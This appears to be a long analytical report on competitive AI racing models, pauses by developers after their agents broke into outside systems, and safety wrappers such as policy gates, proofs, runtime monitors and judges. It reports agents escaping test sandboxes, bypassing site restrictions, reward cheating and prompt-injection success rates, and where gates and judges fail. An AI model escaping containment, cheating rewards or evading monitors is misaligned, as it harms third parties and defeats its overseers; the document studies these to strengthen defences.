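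*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

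Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity, and it ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams with µ = e = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning in the rival's place is worth 0.8 to it, so its expected payoff rises by about 0.008. But the drop also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to cut safety, and so does its rival.

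Each team stops at 0.5, where cutting precautions further would gain it as much as it would lose. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions.

In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability settle at s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so extra risk costs it less and safety falls to 0.2. Here is the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give when µ = 1:

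| Whose capability a team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a leading team can see when its lead is small. When every team's capability is public, the leader lowers its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. That level of safety is the size of the lead divided by e, so a leader who is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival accepts a 90% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to the top row, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Public benchmarks now give companies a fair idea of their own and their rivals' capabilities, which probably moves them down the table.

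More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Racing is also safer in general when capability matters a great deal, because cutting corners then gains a team very little.

### Where permissions fit the model

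The model applies to permissions when looser settings make a product more attractive and other people bear part of the harm. A developer that removes approval prompts can offer an agent that finishes work overnight, but if a customer's file leaks, the customer is harmed. If one developer does this, the others have a reason to follow.

But tighter limits don't always slow an agent down. The airline gates often raised task success, and Claude Code's sandbox removed most of its permission prompts. A developer can gain customers by adding limits like these. The market for agents also has no single winner. A disaster in the model is final, but a real developer can restore a strict default after a bad month. Customers also notice some failures, so an agent that deletes the wrong files costs its maker sales even if no rival is close.

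The model fits the companies' own research better. Sealing a test environment or checking a training task for flaws can delay the next AI model, and customers can't see whether a company has done either. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. These flaws matter for containment because some reward cheating. When the company deliberately trained an AI model on 80 such environments, it tended to break out of a simulated sandbox to get a better score.

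Anthropic doesn't blame its rivals for the backlog, and a company with no competitors could also fall behind on its own checks. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect fierce competition to produce this trade, because it gives developers a reason to assign people and AI systems to capabilities instead of safety research.

### Rivalry or ordinary demand?

Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest dated example of a product changing its defaults. It was released as a preview in March 2026 and became the default on some plans in August. Anthropic's stated reasons are about its users' time and attention, and Microsoft gives a similar reason for wanting its cloud-repair agent to ask less often.

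User demand alone could explain the loosening, since even a monopolist would want to sell an agent that wastes less of its customers' time. If developers loosened their defaults soon after a competitor did, while their own users behaved as before, that would suggest competition also plays a part. No study seems to have checked for this pattern, so nobody knows how much of the loosening is due to competition.

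Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the causes of haste in research. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up. Each company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by some minimum amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. For N racing companies, the hurdle is

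Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the rate at which a company discounts later income, κ measures how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The first term has the factor N because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates.

With three companies, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at a half. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, which add up to a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for all three, the hurdle would be 0.25%, because no company could get ahead and each would take the whole danger into account. The companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race, and in 69 months with a 6% chance under the common rule.

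Rivalry accounts for most of the hurdle here largely because of how Gan set up the calculation. The model assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and κ is set to the value that makes them choose that share. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts. Rivalry's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if one removes rivalry first, and 39% if one first makes each company count all the danger its own research adds. Gan's result therefore shows only that if the danger is that high and companies still race that fast, impatience and shared danger can't be the only reasons.

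### Companies that slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks. It also suspended many research jobs involving its next system, Astra, until they could meet a stricter security standard. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes the company saying its largest planned run "remains on hold" while it gathers evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening, since Astra might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

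Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. During that time, it built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It made a separate version for training to avoid rewarding models for evading the classifier. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting review.

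Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that in early April, months before the company discovered the break-ins, it began moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and some researchers moved to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had returned by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month that spring and found problems in more than 10% of them.

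No break-in had forced Anthropic to do any of this, which counts against the simplest version of the racing argument. But the company was partly protecting itself. It feared that well-resourced attackers would target its new Mythos model, and a company in a race has a strong reason to stop others from stealing its best model. Competition can reward limits that keep attackers out, but it gives companies less reason to protect outsiders from their own agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring effort did not cover the tests in which its agents later got out.

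In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. In August, Anthropic had made offline testing the default only for hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases that preceded the cut, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut access even though it judged the effects minimal and these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

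By testing offline, the company gave up convenience and useful information about how an agent behaves on the real web. It did not impose the same limit on its customers, whose agents browse the web every day.

These pauses show that a leading developer can slow down briefly without losing its place. OpenAI was selling an Astra model to the public by November. But the pauses don't show that a developer could slow down for long. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks agents can complete grows by about 9% in two weeks, and OpenAI probably lost less than that because it stopped only some of its training. The two companies also paused at about the same time, which limited what either could lose to the other.

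### Pressure for tighter limits

Business customers can demand limits in a contract that binds the developer. So far they seem to favor tighter limits in some cases and looser ones in others. Many companies want administrators to be able to restrict what employees' agents can reach, but Garner Health gave up its hand-maintained lists of permitted commands once auto mode was available. A customer is also likely to care more about its own data than about strangers its agent might harm.

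Liability law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. In Gan's terms, it makes a company count more of the danger it creates. It should work best for ordinary losses, such as a deleted database, where the victim can identify the product responsible and price the damage. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't pay. A developer may also argue that a user who switched off the checks accepted the risk, which gives the developer a reason to let users switch them off.

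Developers can impose rules on organisations that want something from them. Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep hacking exercises offline by default, to verify that they are offline before each evaluation, and to have the model probe the sandbox under close supervision. It has resumed outside testing with these practices in place. Because the rules rest on private leverage, they depend on Anthropic continuing to insist on them.

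A company's rules for itself are easier to change. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safety thresholds, now that its models are approaching the highest of them. The revision may well be stricter, but OpenAI is writing the rules it has to obey. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027. Training a model on such a code would make it more likely to respect a limit, but separate software would still have to enforce the limit.

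The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary as well. Gan notes that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Such audits could help even without penalties. For example, an auditor might have found that Anthropic assumed its test machines were offline and that nobody had checked.

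Gan's model also suggests how competition could reduce the benefit of added safety. In one scenario, every company must raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. Because research is then less dangerous, the companies race harder and raise the share that goes to capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but it would be 4% with the same safety effort and a common rule on speed. Better wrappers could lose some of their benefit in the same way if every developer uses the added safety to give agents more to do.

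### Slowing down together

Companies have a reason to want a rule that binds their rivals too. In Gan's model of N companies, when one slows down, the others slow down a little if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each company keeps whoever wins, and speed up if it is less. With three companies, the threshold is three times that value. Gan assumes a prize of that size in the baseline case, so a small slowdown by one company has no effect on the others. A voluntary promise by all of them to keep to the safer pace wouldn't hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

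Before the break-ins, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. The idea gained wide support inside the companies in July 2026, when employees published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed within days, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

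The petition asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level. The petition, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), says society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave much the same reason after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism "as soon as possible".

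Verification could increase or reduce the risks companies take. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Gan, however, cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because the teams Armstrong and colleagues studied have no agreement to keep. Racing companies may be safer if they don't know each other's capabilities, but once they have promised to slow down, they need to know whether the others are cheating. A scheme with disclosure but no enforceable limit could therefore be worse than no scheme.

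Critics doubt that governments could ever agree on the other half. US companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up. Axios also reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A summary in *Hugging Face*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, calls the pacing plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "unrealistic" and mostly aimed at political control of AI.

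Others suspect that the companies are serving themselves. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The models give some support to this suspicion. Armstrong and colleagues recommend having fewer teams, which a leading company would also want. Gan's 69-month pace maximises the companies' joint payoff, and the calculation excludes what customers lose by waiting. It also excludes the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the companies, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower.

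A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and its details help show whom it serves. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders most, because they are about to reach it. Expensive licences for every developer would mainly keep out newcomers and do little to stop the leaders from racing one another.

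## Can stronger wrappers keep pace with more capable agents?

Slowing AI development would give developers more time to build good wrappers. They can also use AI to build them faster, since a model that can find a gap in a wrapper can help close it. The model can write rules, look for bugs, and prove that software does what it should. If AI progress improves wrappers as much as it improves agents, agents may never become too capable for wrappers to contain.

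### Turning a written policy into a gate

Researchers wrote most of the airline gates by hand, and somebody would have to revise them whenever the airline changed its rules. *NOMOS* automates much of this work. A language model reads the policy clause by clause and proposes rules that block a tool under some condition. It must choose the conditions from a list of 34 that people wrote beforehand for three kinds of business. The model does this five times, ordinary code checks each proposal, and only the rules that most of the attempts agree on go into the gate. Once the agent is running, the gate decides without using a model.

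Some proposals would have made the agent useless. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until authentication was complete. The code repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop for faults like this. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake, and one of its rules would have blocked every tool the airline agent had.

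A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. A phone company's policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. *NOMOS* reports that replaying old transcripts through the gate exposed the mistake. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that the benchmark had scored as successful.

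Without a gate, 66.3% of the airline agent's attempts to change records broke the policy, as judged by a separate set of hand-written rules. With the gate, 2.6% of the changes that got through broke it. At the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The figures without the gate are high partly because a customer's "yes" is counted as covering only one change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, those figures drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. About half of the shop's remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

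The compiled gates disrupted ordinary work far more on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each setting. One version of the Slack gate let 15 of 105 attacks through, and the agent completed 57% of ordinary tasks. After an automatic repair replaced a rule that never took effect with a broader one that did, no attacks got through, but the agent completed only 14% of ordinary tasks. The broader rule blocks actions aimed at anyone the user hasn't named, but many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the right person by reading.

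Developers may switch off such a strict gate. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate policies into Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released. It reports from field tests that overly narrow policies lead developers to "disable protections entirely", but doesn't say how often.

Mondl and colleagues' benchmark results may include an example of such a policy. Hong and colleagues had assembled 88 medical rules and enforced 23 of them with hand-written gates. Mondl and colleagues gave their system all 88 and replayed recorded runs through the new gate. It stopped 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which an agent that already had the hand-written gates tried to write to a medical record. They take this as a sign that their gate covers more of the policy. That may be right, since the rules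 that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. But a gate that blocked all writing would score just as well, and they didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still finish.

### What a proof adds to a gate

Tests and replays can find faults in a gate, but they cover only the cases that someone tries. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a gate in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They separately defined when a tool call complies with a policy, which can depend on earlier events, such as whether the customer confirmed the exact exchange. They then proved that the gate allows only calls that comply, for every policy in their language and every possible history.

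The proof also covers missing data. If a rule forbids refunds on used tickets and a ticket's status is blank, the gate treats the blank as an error and blocks the call. A poorly designed gate might allow the refund because the ticket is not marked as used.

The proof takes the policy as given. A language model drafted the 45 rules for three businesses and people corrected them, so the gate would enforce any mistake that both missed. The guarantee also depends on accurate facts and on every consequential call passing through the gate. The proof does not cover how a conversation is turned into a record of what the customer agreed to. In the tests, another model produced that record.

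Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes on τ²-bench without the gate and none with it. When the gate's refusals included an explanation, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance. On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, the gate reduced the success of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test had read-only permission, so their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success did not fall in telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely involve changing anything.

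A gate on tool calls can do little when the harm is in the agent's reply. Such attacks in customer service and travel succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it.

### Proving the software underneath

A proven gate is only one part of the trusted base. The operating system beneath it and the libraries that handle its data can also have flaws. Proving such software correct used to be extremely slow. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the effort for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a total of about 25, which includes designing and writing the kernel.

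Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, since a language model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its work.

Anthropic and its partner Theorem have since had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries over a few weeks. They started from the libraries' fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing tries only some of those inputs. Each proof applies only to its test program, running as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and doesn't rule out other bugs in the library.

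The closest result to a proven sandbox comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system used for teaching. Among other things, they proved that no program running on xv6 can corrupt the kernel's memory.

| Software | What the proof covers | What it leaves out | Effort |
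|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, 7,500 lines of C | The code matches a precise description of what the kernel should do | Boot code, some hand-written assembly, hardware faults, leaks through timing | 20 person-years |
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | No crash, memory error or failed check on inputs under 64 MB | Other uses of the libraries, and programs with several threads | A few weeks |
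| xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly | The kernel's internal rules always hold, and programs cannot corrupt its memory | Leaks from one program to another, and whether programs ever finish | 102 days |

Most agents don't run on RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

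### Hardware, configuration and the wrong rule

A proof about software always assumes something about the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its assumptions. One is that no device writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel. Another is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, which the seL4 team knows is false because the model leaves out timing. An agent that can't break the kernel might therefore still read secrets from small differences in how long operations take.

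The assumptions can also contain bugs. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the official model of the processor, which was part of their trusted base. The blog kirancodes.me describes a similar case in lean-zip, a library for compressed files. Its compression code had proofs, but the code that reads an archive's headers had none and relied on a size that an attacker could set. The software that runs all Lean programs also had a memory flaw. Lean gates like the one Sankar and colleagues built depend on such software too.

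A proof also doesn't cover how people set the software up. A perfect kernel would not have fixed Anthropic's misconfigured tests or stopped the theft of files through Claude Cowork's allowlist. Proofs could have helped most against Trail of Bits' agent, which exploited flaws in the virtual machine's software. In OpenAI's case, both the sandbox and the package service would have needed a security proof.

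The proven statement may also not be the one people wanted. The main theorem about xv6 covers what a user sees after typing "echo hello world". It lists the outputs that the system may produce but doesn't require any output, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it. The researchers had to run the system to confirm that it works. seL4's developers also test their verified code to check that the specification matches what they expect.

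Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, think in *The proof is in the spec* that writing specifications has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean very different things when they call software "formally verified". It is easy to specify that a program must have no memory errors, because nobody ever wants them, but a specification for an agent that manages someone's finances would have to define which payments the person would want.

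### Taking over in time

Gates mostly respond to a bad action by blocking it. Engineers who build control systems, such as those in aircraft, often can't do that, because a plane whose controls stop responding will crash. They instead use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complicated one before it's too late to recover.

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped develop in the 1990s, is a well-known design of this type. In it, a basic controller that engineers can fully verify backs up an advanced one that they can't. The advanced controller runs as long as the basic one could still rescue the system. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose new flight-control software was backed by a second controller based on the older 747's.

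The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an AI system drives a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor makes one decision a second, the car travels another 20 metres before the next one. The monitor therefore has to brake when the wall is less than 60 metres away, so a rule that only forbade hitting the wall would act too late.

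Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this reasoning to language-model agents. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from a situation s to failure, such as the gap between a car and an obstacle, or between a bank balance and the user's monthly living costs. The value of a situation is

V(s) = max over strategies of (min over time of ℓ)

V is the smallest margin by which the system will avoid failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. The monitor lets the agent's action through if V will still be positive afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an action from a fallback strategy. Computer scientists call a similar monitor a "shield" when it protects a controller that learns by trial and error.

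To calculate V, developers need a model of how the world responds to each action. They also need a fallback that works. A car's physics are well understood, and it can usually brake. A general-purpose agent on a desktop deals with websites, colleagues and programs that nobody has modelled, and it may have no fallback that is safe in every situation.

Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to estimate V, rather than calculate it exactly, and to choose the fallback action. They report that the model kept agents from crashing and overspending in simulations without hurting their performance. The method can therefore be used where nobody can write down the equations, but its monitor is a model-based judge and can be wrong about when to step in.

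Doing nothing can be dangerous for office software too. Suppose an agent is moving a company's website to a new server. It shuts down the old server, and then the gate blocks the command that starts the new one. The gate has enforced its policy, but the website is down. In Sankar and colleagues' medical tests, the gate blocked agents from registering patients. Mondl and colleagues' system blocks every action if its policy engine fails, which they describe as putting safety ahead of availability. But in a hospital, losing availability can itself be unsafe.

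For many digital tasks, the best available fallback is an undo. If the wrapper copies the files first, it can restore them whatever the agent does, without having to predict the agent's plans. It can also refuse to start a server move unless the policy permits both the final step and the steps needed to reverse the move. An undo doesn't work for emails, payments or leaked data, but Anthropic estimates that such actions are rare. A wrapper could therefore let most actions run with an undo available and keep its strictest checks for the few that can't be reversed.

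### Covering what rules miss

Many developers add layers that don't depend on exact rules. Training can make a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and a judge can check replies that a gate does not check. *NOMOS* reports that 1.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. That is a low rate for a defence that requires no policy, but an attacker can keep trying.

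Judges and gates tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them. NOMOS had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 changes that hand-written rules had already classified. Claude and the rules disagreed on 77. Claude was wrong in 30 of those cases, according to the records. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier were too old for the airline's 24-hour cancellation window. The rules were wrong in three cases, and nearly all the rest depended on how to interpret the policy, such as whether a customer's "yes" covered one change or several.

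A gate should therefore decide anything that depends on a recorded fact, and a judge should handle the rest. If an attack succeeds against the agent 2% of the time and a judge misses 17% of the resulting actions, about 0.3% of attacks get past both, assuming the two fail independently. They may not, because the agent and the judge are often similar models, and a text that works on one may work on the other. A sandbox or a spending cap is a useful addition because it limits the damage even when both fail on the same attack.

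### Which side gains more from AI?

Wrappers have gained most from faster proofs. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI to verify xv6, which is about the same size as the verified part of seL4, in 102 days, including the time to build their tools. The comparison is rough, since the two proofs establish different things and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on years of earlier research. They also had to guide the AI closely, with prompts that added up to about three times the length of their paper. Even so, verification clearly takes much less work than it did.

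A proof also keeps its value as agents improve. If a program is proven not to crash on any input under 64 MB, a more capable agent won't find one that crashes it unless one of the proof's assumptions is false. Ordinary bug fixing offers no such assurance, because another bug may remain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws that its models had found in open-source software, and it knew of patches for 629. Maintainers had probably had little time to address the latest reports, but the gap still suggests that AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Galois, which sells formal verification, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that proofs could end this race between finding and fixing flaws. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs while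 writing the library proofs.

So far, though, the proofs cover only a small part of what agents' wrappers depend on. A teaching kernel has a few thousand lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions. An agent looking for a way out can ignore the proven parts and search the rest. Developers could move agents onto small, proven systems, but those systems would have to run the browsers and programming tools that people want agents to use.

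There is less evidence that AI is improving policies as quickly. In the airline tests, rules compiled by a model small enough to run on a company's own machines did about as well as rules from a leading model or from people, though the tests were too small to rule out a modest difference. This suggests that a better model adds little once people have listed the conditions that matter. For open-ended work, somebody still has to write that list. A more capable model could propose one, but if it misunderstands what the user wants, a proof checker won't detect the error.

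Judges and training should improve along with the models they are built from, but attackers can use better models too. On DTap, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest model and 74.4% against one about eleven times its size. The rate was 40.3% for a newer and larger model, so this trend can reverse. The gate reduced the rates for these three models to 3.3%, 11.0% and 3.7%. It gave far more protection than the newer model's improvements did, but the test allowed the agents to change almost nothing.
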